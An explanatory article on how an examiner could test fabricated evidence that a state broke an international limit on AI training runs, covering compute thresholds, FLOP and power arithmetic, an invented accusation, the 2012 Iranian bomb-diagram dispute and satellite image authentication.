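# Fabricated evidence that a state is running prohibited AI training, and how to test it

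## What a limit on AI training would prohibit and what evidence a violation would leave

Fabricated evidence of prohibited AI training is false material that someone has made to show that a state broke an international limon training artificial intelligence. The accuser would submit a file of satellite images, electricity records, readings from chips, logs, invoices and perhaps a copy of a model. A person or body, here called the Examiner, would have to judge whether the file is genuine. If it is not, the accuser is framing a state that kept the agreement. As of early December 2026, no international limit on training is in force, so no Examiner has yet had to judge such a file. The methods for testing one come from measurements on real chips and power grids, from simulations, and from fields with a longer history of forgery and inspection.

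### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. The computer runs the model on a batch of data, measures the error in its output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference and does not change the weights.

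Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The work runs on AI chips, processors such as Nvidia's H100, which can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and about twice as many at the coarser 8-bit precision. Real runs fall short of that peak because chips wait for data and for each other, and the share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilization. The duration follows from a division:

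time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

A compute threshold is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which an agreement forbids a training run or requires a state to declare it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty around such thresholds. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they set thresholds on the operations used to train it.

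Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. For models that already exist when the agreement starts, the draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. These are low lines. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues also worked out how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach the two main thresholds, assuming 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization:

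| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

An Examiner can see from this table that any operator of a large data center has the capacity to break the limit, so proof of capacity is very weak evidence of a violation. The table also shows that "a prohibited run" can mean quite different events, such as one afternoon of training at a huge, lawful site or twelve days in an undeclared building.

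### Two designs for an agreement

The MIRI draft would require states to move all clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, file a register of the chips with serial numbers where available, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The facilities would have inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and monitoring of power, heat and network traffic. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP in advance, and get written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors. An Examiner would therefore start with a large store of reference material collected before anyone had a reason to forge evidence.

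*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) analyzes a milder agreement between Washington and Beijing. Both states could train models of any size, but each would have to declare runs above an agreed size in advance and let the other monitor them. This would give each state warning of the other's large runs. Laboratories, cloud companies and data center operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access when they did not match.

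The MIRI draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. In Daley's case, a run of that size is lawful if the state declared it, so an accuser must also show that the state did not. The secretariat can check its own files for a declaration, so the remaining dispute is over whether the run happened and how large it was. A forger might therefore start with genuine records of a small, lawful run and alter them to make the run look larger.

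### Where diplomacy stands

No government has signed an agreement like either design. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still counted that as the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China.

At the September 2026 summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese State Council confirmed both arrangements, though it called the technology AI, while the White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The channel's purpose and limits are unclear. Stan's *US and China agree a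 super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

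Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of November 28, neither government had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

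None of this limits training, but one government can use the incident channel to make an accusation to the other. So far there is no public procedure for judging any evidence that might come with the accusation.

### What a large run leaves behind, and who holds it

Daley calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", since it needs chips, power and coordinated people. Different parties hold the evidence it leaves, and the data center's operator has the most direct evidence. This consists of logs of each computing job, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), and telemetry (chips' and servers' own readings of their power, temperature and load). Some hardware also produces attestations, which are reports that a chip signs with a secret key.

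| Holder | Traces | Can the Examiner get a copy without going through the accuser? |
|---|---|---|
| Data center operator | Job logs, code, checkpoints, final weights, telemetry, attestations | Only if the accused state cooperates or an inspection takes place |
| Electric utility | Metered consumption, grid connection records | Yes, though the accused state may control the utility |
| Chip maker, distributors, server makers | Sales and shipping records, serial numbers | Yes, often from a company in another country |
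| Satellite companies | Dated images of buildings, substations and cooling equipment; heat readings | Yes, from the archive or from a competitor that imaged the same site |
| Intelligence services | Intercepts, their own imagery, agents' reports, stolen documents | Rarely |
| Staff and contractors | Testimony, photographs, copied documents | Sometimes, by interview |

The right-hand column matters most to an Examiner. If an accuser supplies an invoice or a satellite image, the Examiner can ask the original holder for the same item and compare the two. The Examiner can check a leaked log this way only if the accused state, which has its own secrets to protect, opens its systems.

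Intelligence material is worse still, and an agreement would rely heavily on it. The technical body that Scher and colleagues propose would have no spy service and would depend on member states to bring it what they find. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has used satellite images and documents from member states, including in the case of Iran's undeclared enrichment. They also note that intelligence services commonly forbid a recipient to pass material on without the originator's permission. An Examiner bound by that rule might be unable to show a damning document to the accused, who may be the only party able to point out what is wrong with it.

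Outsiders can observe a building much more easily than the computation inside it. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computing without cooperation, though they can learn the broad outline of investment in chips and power. The images and electricity records in a file can therefore be authentic and still fail to show that anyone trained a model. The claim that a run took place and passed 10^24 FLOP will usually rest on logs, telemetry or weights, and only the operator has the originals.

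The evidence available depends on the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues rate satellite surveillance and electricity monitoring as very useful for international checks on clusters of 10,000 H100s or more. For clusters of 1,000, they rate satellites as only somewhat useful and give electricity monitoring no role, and at 100 neither helps. Sales records, inspections and human sources are still available at that size. An accusation against a small site therefore relies more on documents and testimony than an accusation against a large one.

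### Who might forge the traces

Neither Scher and colleagues nor Daley lists possible forgers, so an Examiner has to infer them from the consequences of a finding of guilt. Under the MIRI draft, any unauthorized run above the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. The governing council can then demand extra monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions. Any member state with "credible evidence" may also act alone, after other measures or immediately in an emergency, using means that range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centers. The council reviews such an action, but it cannot undo a strike.

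**A rival party to the agreement** has the most obvious motive. A successful forgery could deprive its competitor of chips, trade or an entire facility. It could also supply the "extraordinary events" that the draft requires of a state that wants to withdraw. Even a failed forgery may help the rival if it leads to an inspection. Daley points out that inspectors who check one training run could learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve national security. The same worry about espionage affected the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven.

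Under the draft, the United States and China are the council's first members, and council decisions, including those on inspections, need consensus. A file accusing either country could not lead to a formal inspection unless that country agreed. This rival would realistically be aiming its forgery at the other great power's government, which might be ready to act alone.

**A third state** may want the agreement to fail. States outside the MIRI draft would face a presumption of denial when they tried to buy AI chips, and a quarrel between Washington and Beijing could end that restriction. A smaller member might have a narrower aim, such as getting the council to take away a regional enemy's hardware. In that case, no veto would protect the accused state. A third state also gains most from a false flag, a forgery that appears to come from somebody else.

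**A faction inside either country** could forge evidence without its government's orders or knowledge. In the accusing state, the faction might be an agency, a company or a political group that wants the limit gone. Daley describes how opponents of the test ban used real technical uncertainty to argue that no verification could be adequate, and a forged violation would serve such opponents better than uncertainty. In the accused state, the faction might be officials who want to ruin a rival ministry or laboratory. Individual employees also have motives, because the MIRI draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families and lets them report anonymously. Most whistleblowers would presumably be honest, but an Examiner has most reason to fear a dishonest insider, who has access to genuine letterheads, server names and perhaps keys.

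All of them would benefit if a complaint were handled hastily. The draft requires an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, while a forger can prepare for as long as it likes.

### Framing is not concealment turned around

Research on verifying AI agreements mostly considers states that falsely claim to comply, rather than accusers who fabricate evidence of a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) casts the inspected state as a "Prover" who tries to demonstrate compliance, "perhaps falsely", to a "Verifier", and Harack and colleagues use the same two roles. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, plan for a well-resourced state that cheats. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI systems, treats forged logs and audits as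 a serious problem, but its concern is "fabricated compliance", in which the operator forges them to look innocent. The MIRI draft likewise protects people who report the "falsification of declarations" but has no matching clause on falsified accusations. Its closest provisions require whistleblowers to act in good faith and let states complain about the misuse of protective actions.

Some tools for detecting violations can also help expose fabricated evidence. One is the hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file and that changes if the file changes. If an operator publishes hashes of its logs as it goes, it cannot secretly rewrite them later. An innocent operator can also use the hashes to show which version of a log existed at the time, and a forged version will not match. Secret keys, however, could help an accuser fabricate evidence. Scher and Thiergart worry that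 an operator could extract the key from a chip and fake the chip's location. An accuser who steals that key could make a chip that never moved appear to be somewhere else.

An inspector looking for concealed training fears missing a violation and so treats an ambiguous reading as suspicious. That approach does not carry over to testing for fabricated evidence. Scher and Thiergart think it will be hard to tell training from other work by power consumption alone when a state is trying to disguise the training. If so, it is also hard to rule out training when an accuser presents a week of ordinary inference as a prohibited run. A regime that leans toward suspicion will catch more violators, but it will also convict more innocent states, which is what a forger wants.

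A state's refusal to give inspectors access is also harder to interpret, and it can't be treated as an admission of guilt. The state may be hiding a violation, but an innocent state may also refuse to keep inspectors from learning other sensitive information, for all the reasons Daley gives.

The Examiner has one advantage over an inspector looking for a cheat. A cheating operator owns the machines and can alter the original records, but an outside forger usually has to imitate records whose originals are held by the operator, the utility, the chip maker and the satellite company, any of which may contradict the forgery. This advantage is smaller against an insider, or an intruder who plants false records in the operator's own systems. A specific accusation is also easier for the accused state to rebut. Harack and colleagues count the burden of proving a negative among the basic difficulties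 of verification, and no state can show that nobody trained anything anywhere on its territory. But it may well be able to show that 1,000 particular chips in one building did not run for twelve days in March. An Examiner should therefore make the accuser name the building, the dates and the chips before testing anything else, and treat reluctance to do so as a warning sign.

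## Do the chips, power, cooling and staff in the accusation fit together?

Once an accuser has named a building, dates and a set of chips, the Examiner can check whether those chips could physically have run in that building on those dates. The check uses arithmetic and needs no help from the accused state, and it can expose a careless forgery within an hour. It only works if the accuser cannot quietly change the numbers afterwards, so the Examiner has to secure the file first.

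### Taking in the file

The Examiner should ask for each item in the form its first holder had: the satellite company's image file rather than a slide, the server's original log rather than a printout, and the meter readings rather than a chart. Each conversion strips out the time stamps, serial numbers and formatting that later tests depend on.

Accusers will often refuse to release original files, sometimes for honest reasons. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) explains that a member state of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might share photographs of a suspect site but will degrade them first to protect its methods, which makes them harder to authenticate. A blurred photograph is therefore no sign of forgery, though blurring would also help a forger. If the accuser won't release an original, the Examiner can ask for its hash. If the original surfaces later, the hash will show whether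 it is the same file that the accuser held at the start. The accuser could also let one expert read the original on its own premises.

The Examiner hashes every file on receipt, puts the hashes in a dated list, and gives copies of the list to the accuser, the accused and a third party. Anyone can then confirm that the file under discussion is the one the Examiner received. The hash is not evidence that the contents are true, because a forged log can be hashed like any other file.

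The list should also record who obtained each item, from whom, when, and what they removed. Inspectors can keep a full record when they collect the evidence themselves. When the IAEA arranged for samples from the Iranian military site at Parchin in September 2015, it made sure that they came from the right location and kept a chain of custody, according to its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015). An accuser's file will usually lack the first entry in this record, because the accuser doesn't want to reveal how it got the material.

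Next, the Examiner lists the accusation's claims on a single sheet: the site, the dates, the number and model of chips, the total FLOP and the megawatts. Beside each claim, the Examiner records the document it came from and how the accuser arrived at it. The method matters because two numbers can check each other only if they have separate origins. If an analyst counted chips from invoices and multiplied by a standard wattage to get the site's power, the chips and the power will agree whether or not the site exists.

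The accuser should sign the sheet before seeing any results. The Examiner should also decide in advance how large a mismatch will count, because it is tempting to choose a tolerance after seeing the answer.

### An invented file

Take an invented accusation. A state carried out a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 60 days, on 16,000 H100s, in one building that drew 22 megawatts (MW). The formula for a run's duration, rearranged, gives the total:

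total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Sixty days is 5.18 million seconds, and an H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations a second (teraFLOP/s). For utilization, 40 percent is a fair assumption: Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 H100s. So:

16,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (5.18 × 10^6) ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

That result is a third of the compute claimed in the file. It is close to the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reported for its own run on a cluster of this size. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 60 days at the same utilization, the operator would need about 49,000 chips.

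Even if all 16,000 chips ran at full peak for all 60 days, which no cluster does, they would deliver 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than the accusation requires. The accusation as written is therefore impossible in 16-bit arithmetic.

The accused state could still have committed a serious violation in this building, because 16,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 44 hours. Under Daley's milder agreement, which allows declared runs of any size, the accusation might rest entirely on the wrong total, since a forger could have tripled the total in the records of a lawful run.

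### From chips to a building

A cluster needs electricity, cooling, wiring, floor space and staff roughly in proportion to its number of chips. The Examiner can calculate these needs for the invented run with the 16,000 chips in the file and with the 49,000 that the claimed total requires, then check which version fits the rest of the evidence.

In *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) give an H100's power draw as 700 watts when computing and about 100 when idle. They assume that 90 percent of the power from the grid reaches the chips, so each working chip draws 778 watts from the grid, and 100,000 of them draw 77.8 MW. At that rate, 16,000 working chips draw 12.4 MW.

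The 22 MW in the file is legitimately higher than 778 watts per chip would give, because 778 watts leaves out the ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards that share a server with the chips. Nvidia rates its standard eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Servers seldom draw their full rating, so this figure leaves some room for network switches and storage. Adding 9 percent for cooling and electrical losses, as at an efficient modern site, gives about 1.39 kilowatts per chip, or 22 MW for 16,000 chips and 68 MW for 49,000. The chip count and power in the invented file are therefore consistent with each other, but neither is consistent with the FLOP total.

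| | 16,000 H100s | 49,000 H100s | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, chips alone | 12.4 MW | 38 MW | 778 W per chip |
| Power, whole site | 22 MW | 68 MW | 1.39 kW per chip |
| Energy over 60 days | 32 GWh | 98 GWh | Constant full load |
| Cooling water in circulation | 530 liters/s | 1,600 liters/s | Water warms by 10 °C |
| Or cooling air | 1,800 m³/s | 5,600 m³/s | Air warms by 10 °C |
| Water lost to evaporation | 780 m³/day | 2,400 m³/day | All heat leaves this way |
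| Transformer load | 23 MVA | 72 MVA | Power factor of 0.95 |
| Network switches | 1,250 | 3,800 | 64 ports, full bandwidth |
| Server racks | 500 | 1,500 | Four servers per rack |
| Floor for racks and aisles | 1,500 m² | 4,600 m² | 3 m² per rack |

Some rows are much more certain than others. The heat figure is as certain as the power figure, because practically all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. A site that draws 22 MW must therefore remove 22 MW of heat, but its designer can choose how. A liter of water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as a liter of air for the same rise in temperature, so dense clusters tend to bring water to the chips, while older designs blow air through the racks. Outside the building, the site can evaporate water in cooling towers or release the heat to the air through dry coolers, which resemble large car radiators. Dry coolers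 evaporate almost no water, so a small water bill doesn't disprove the accusation. Having too few cooling units of any kind for 68 MW is much better evidence against it.

Transformers also limit how much power a site can draw. Engineers rate them in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and the rating is slightly higher than the megawatts delivered. An operator of the smaller site might install two 25 MVA units, each able to carry the whole load if the other failed. Even together, they could not supply 68 MW. An accuser who alleges the larger run but whose file shows that substation has to explain where the rest of the power came from. On-site gas turbines could have supplied it, but their fuel deliveries and exhaust heat would leave traces.

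The switch count comes from how engineers wire a large cluster. Each H100 usually has its own network port, and a cluster of this size needs three layers of switches so that any chip can reach any other at full speed. With 64-port switches, that takes five switches for every 64 chips. Operators often save money by using fewer switches in the top layer, so a real count may be well below the table's. Few forgers would think of the switches, though, and a file with invoices for 16,000 chips and only forty switches describes chips in storage rather than a working cluster.

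Floor space is an even less precise check. An old hall might cool only two of these servers per rack, while a liquid-cooled hall might cool eight, so 16,000 chips could fill anywhere from 250 to 1,000 racks. The electrical and cooling rooms can easily double the space needed.

Staff numbers are the weakest check. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people once leave and sickness are included, so a site with ten such posts employs around 50 technicians, guards and electricians. A site three times as large might need three times as many staff or hardly any more, and the engineers who run the training can work in another city. The Examiner can therefore use staffing for little more than rejecting absurd claims, such as a secret site with 49,000 chips and six employees.

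Two details are worth checking even when the totals agree. First, the accuser should say whether "22 MW" is the peak draw, the average draw or the capacity in the grid contract. In the model that Chaudhary and colleagues use, a chip computes for four-fifths of each training step and falls toward idle while it exchanges data with the others, so its average draw is about 17 percent below its peak. The regular swings this creates in the power supply can be tested separately. The second detail is whether the figures agree too well. Real sites have broken servers, half-empty racks and spare transformers, so if every quantity in a file is an exact multiple of 16,000, somebody probably calculated the quantities instead of observing them. That person may have been the accuser's own analyst, which is why the sheet of claims records where each number came from.

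### When the accuser changes the claim

The accuser could respond to these calculations by saying that the run used 8-bit arithmetic. Running continuously at the H100's 8-bit peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, 16,000 chips could deliver 1.64 × 10^26 FLOP in 60 days, so the claimed total would require about 61 percent utilization. The accuser would not have to change the number of chips, the dates or the 22 MW figure.

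Reaching 61 percent of the 8-bit peak is physically possible but would be hard to achieve. DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison because its developer trained it largely in 8-bit arithmetic. The run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek reported using roughly 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. That works out at about 300 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 15 percent of the 8-bit peak. The figure is low partly because doubling the speed of the arithmetic does not double the speed of the memory or the network, so the chips spend a larger share of their time waiting for data. Some steps also have to stay at higher precision. Engineers have had time to improve on DeepSeek's software, so a newer run could exceed 15 percent, but the accuser is now alleging a run four times as efficient as DeepSeek's, sustained for two months.

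The Examiner should treat this as a new accusation, record it on a second sheet with its own date, and keep the first sheet on the record. Unlike the old version, the new one requires the training code to call 8-bit routines and the logs to show each chip averaging about 1,200 teraFLOP/s over the whole 60 days, including the time lost to hardware failures. If the original file contains a log that reports 16-bit training or 40 percent utilization, the new accusation contradicts the accuser's own evidence.

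The accuser could also repair the claim by lengthening the run to 183 days, adding 33,000 chips at another site, or cutting the claimed total to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. An honest accuser may well need one of these revisions, since an intelligence analyst who photographed a building and guessed how much computation took place inside can be wrong. The Examiner should check whether the revision comes with new evidence, such as a document showing the later end date, or only with a new assumption that makes the numbers fit.

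The size of an error sometimes shows where it came from. Nvidia's product sheets also list 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit work, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips half the numbers in a calculation. Ordinary training doesn't use it. If a file describes a 16-bit run and its total only adds up with the larger figure, somebody probably copied the number from a product sheet. Either a forger or a hurried analyst could have made that mistake.

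### What the sums cannot catch

A forger can do the same arithmetic and claim 3 × 10^25 FLOP for this cluster instead of 10^26. That claim would pass every calculation above, so passing is very weak evidence that a file is genuine. The test is also imprecise. If utilization could be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent, 16,000 H100s deliver between 2.5 and 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, and the test can't rule out any claim in that range. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists predicting the best utilization an operator could reach for a given job and cluster, and the power that would go with it, as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, a mismatch of less than a factor of two is only a reason to question the accuser about it.

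These calculations are weakest when the accusation names a real data center that does lawful work. Its chips, power, cooling and staff will be consistent with each other because they are real, and the forger needs to invent only what the chips were doing. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) puts traditional data centers at up to 100 MW and today's AI training campuses at 300 MW to 10 gigawatts. Size doesn't help expose the forgery here, because both 22 MW and 68 MW are within the range of an ordinary data center that has never trained a large model.

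An innocent operator can respond with its own records. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check the entries, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The verifier could rerun a sample of the listed jobs, or use power meters to estimate the site's total computing and compare it with the register.

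How much the operator must account for depends heavily on the threshold. In 60 days, 16,000 chips provide 23 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million, so an operator with only 16,000 chips can refute that claim without opening the register. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000, or 3 percent of the total. To rule it out, the operator would have to account convincingly for 97 percent of its chip-hours. Few operators keep records that good, and a forger who knows this will choose a site with many chips and allege a run that needs only a small share of them.

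Training can also spread over several buildings. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together. They expect a state breaking an agreement to prefer this, since small sites are easier to hide. This is one reason they favor tracking chips over searching for secret buildings. Ten such sites could hold the 49,000 chips in the invented case, and each would draw about 7 MW, which is ordinary for a data center.

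This can mislead the Examiner in either direction. The figures in a true accusation may not add up because the accuser found only one of several sites and attributed the whole run to it. A false accusation may pass the same check if the accuser is allowed to say vaguely that the rest happened elsewhere. The Examiner can handle both cases by asking for the other sites. The missing 33,000 chips need 46 MW of power, floor space and data links to the first building, and the accuser should list locations and dates for these on the sheet. Until it does, the Examiner can assess only a claim of about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the building the accuser named.

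### The diagram of an Iranian bomb

When the figures in a document don't add up, someone may have forged it, or its genuine author may have made a mistake. Experts faced this question in 2012 with a single sheet of paper about nuclear weapons.

On November 27, the Associated Press (2012) published a diagram that it said showed Iranian scientists simulating a nuclear explosion of about 50 kilotons, more than three times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Officials from "a country critical of Iran's atomic program" had leaked it on condition that they and their country remain anonymous. A diplomat confirmed that it was one of the diagrams the IAEA had cited in a report on Iran the year before. Iran has long accused the United States and Israel of fabricating such evidence. David Albright, whose Institute for Science and International Security follows Iran's program, at first said the diagram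 looked genuine.

Within days, two physicists at the Monterey Institute found that the diagram's two curves, one for the energy released and one for the power, were inconsistent. Power is the rate at which energy is released, so each curve determines the other. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress (2012) calculated that if the energy curve was right, the power should peak at about 3 × 10^8 kilotons per second. The diagram put the peak at 1.7 × 10^13. They called this a "nearly million-fold error", although the two figures differ by a factor of about 57,000. They concluded that the diagram was either slipshod analysis or "an amateurish hoax". If the power curve was right, the bomb would have yielded nearly 2 million kilotons, according to Associated Press' *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried*, whereas the largest bomb ever exploded yielded 57,000 kilotons.

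Albright then pointed out that labeling the power axis in joules per 10 nanoseconds, instead of kilotons per second, brings the yield back to about 50 kilotons. A kiloton is about 4.2 × 10^12 joules, so changing the label shrinks every value on the axis by a factor of roughly 42,000, and 2 million kilotons is 40,000 times 50 kilotons. One wrong label therefore accounts for nearly all of the discrepancy, and the underlying numbers were consistent. Either a tired scientist or a forger working from a real calculation could have made that mistake.

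The invented file does worse on this comparison, where it is off by a factor of three. Confusing 8-bit with 16-bit arithmetic would explain a factor of two, and confusing chips with eight-chip servers would explain a factor of eight, but no single mistake of this kind explains a factor of three. To account for it, the accuser has to change both the assumed arithmetic precision and the assumed utilization.

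Several people made a case for forgery. In *Iranian Bomb Graph Appears Adapted from One on Internet*, the journalist Porter (2012) reported a closely matching graph in an article that Walter Seifritz, a retired Swiss engineer, had published in January 2009. Both power curves had a longer tail on the right. Butt told Porter that someone might have crudely scaled Seifritz's graph up from 18 kilotons to 50, but that he did not know whether the diagram attributed to Iran was genuine. Scott Kemp of MIT also suspected copying from the open literature, which an Iranian researcher could have done as easily as a foreign intelligence service. Although the resemblance helps to explain where the curve came from, it is little evidence of who drew it.

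Butt and Dalnoki-Veress answered Albright in WMD Junction's *A Graphic Distraction*. They accepted that changing the units fixed the error they had found, but raised another that this could not fix. The power in the diagram takes about 130 nanoseconds to peak, while they would expect 30 to 40 in a fission explosion. They also conceded that technical analysis of the contents could not establish the diagram's origin, and that even a perfect match with a published weapons calculation would not settle whether it was real.

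The diagram's defenders replied that real documents contain errors. A senior diplomat told the Associated Press that the IAEA had noticed the flaw soon after receiving the diagram in 2011. The agency suspected that the Iranian scientist Majid Shahriari had deliberately simplified the diagram for officials who would not have understood the original. The agency also had a spreadsheet, thought to be Shahriari's, with data that did give a yield of 50 kilotons.

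Neither point is strong. Porter noted that nobody had explained why officials would find a graph with a huge error easier to understand than a correct one. Butt observed that a forger could have made the spreadsheet from the same data as the graph, in which case their agreement would not be evidence that either was genuine. The spreadsheet would be much stronger evidence if the agency could show that it came from a different source or predated the graph. Shahriari could not be questioned because he was assassinated in 2010.

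Real documents do contain errors, and an Examiner who treats every mistake as proof of forgery will reject good evidence. In 2015 the Associated Press published what it described as a draft agreement on how Iran and the IAEA would inspect Parchin. HuffPost reported that Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, had marked 13 places where the terms or procedures were wrong for the agency, and that he doubted the document was authentic. Weeks later, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, Iranians took the samples there under the direction of inspectors who were not physically present, as an unofficial draft agreement had foreseen. If Rauf had examined that same draft, a document with 13 apparent errors had correctly described an unusual procedure in advance.

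In Arms Control Wonk's *Iran, Immunity and Diagrams* (2012), Jeffrey Lewis, who studies nuclear proliferation, separated two questions that most of the coverage treated as one. Lewis expected that genuine Iranian weapons calculations existed but doubted that this diagram was one of them. The IAEA's final assessment three years later supported the first judgment and did not mention the diagram. The IAEA concluded that Iran had modeled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though it called the calculations "incomplete and fragmented". It also noticed that some wording and dimensions in the intelligence matched papers that Iranians had published openly. Such matches would appear whether the same people had written both or a forger had used the papers as a model.

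## Testing satellite and ground images of a data center

Satellite images are easier to test than the bomb diagram was. The company that took an image usually keeps the original, and its competitors may have photographed the same place in the same week. No independent company had a second copy of the diagram, so experts could only argue about its contents.

### What an image can show

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group tracks AI data centers from space. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when the land was cleared and the roofs were finished. To count the fans on a cooling unit, an analyst needs commercial images with pixels about 30 centimeters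 wide.

A series of dated images can also show when a building began operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. Epoch AI judged that the first building was running by June 11, 2025, because some of its cooling fans showed colored smears in the image. Many satellites record each color a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan can produce these smears. In March 2026, water vapor hung above the first building's cooling towers. A second building had cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. By May, the second building's fans were also turning, and cars were parked outside. The first building has about as much computing power as 19,000 H100s, so it is similar to the 16,000-chip cluster in the invented file.

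None of this reveals what the chips compute, because the fans turn the same way whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI often does not know who uses a site or how much of it they use, and it usually infers the type of chip from sales data and company statements. It also estimates power from the cooling equipment, and expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time. That would be accurate enough to tell a 22 MW site from a 68 MW one, provided the analyst recognizes the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read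 the images, so an Examiner would need trained analysts.

### The provider's original

The Examiner should first ask the company named on the image for its copy. Established operators deliver each image with a record of the sensor, time, location and chain of custody, according to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*. The Examiner can then line up the two images and subtract one from the other, which is the best test for finding a small edit. Where the images agree, almost nothing remains except faint compression noise, while an added row of cooling units shows up as a solid patch.

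The operator may also notice that a picture conflicts with what its satellites can record or have recorded. On February 28, 2026, a color picture of a ship burning at an Iranian naval base appeared on X. It closely resembled an image that the American company Vantor had released that day from WorldView-1, a satellite that records only in black and white. Vantor also exposed a picture of the wrong airport burning, supposedly in Niamey, Niger, because another of its satellites had photographed the Niamey airport on the day of the alleged fire.

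SpaceNews attributes the color picture of the ship, perhaps wrongly, to MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyzes satellite images. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reports that MizarVision publishes only on Weibo and WeChat, and that the company said in February that every X account under its name was an impostor. One of these accounts opened in January with stolen logos and a false location in "Chinatown, Portland". It posted a black-and-white view of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery in flames. The oil tanks were real, but somebody had added the smoke, and the plumes were all at nearly the same stage. If DW is right, the picture of the ship probably came from an impostor too.

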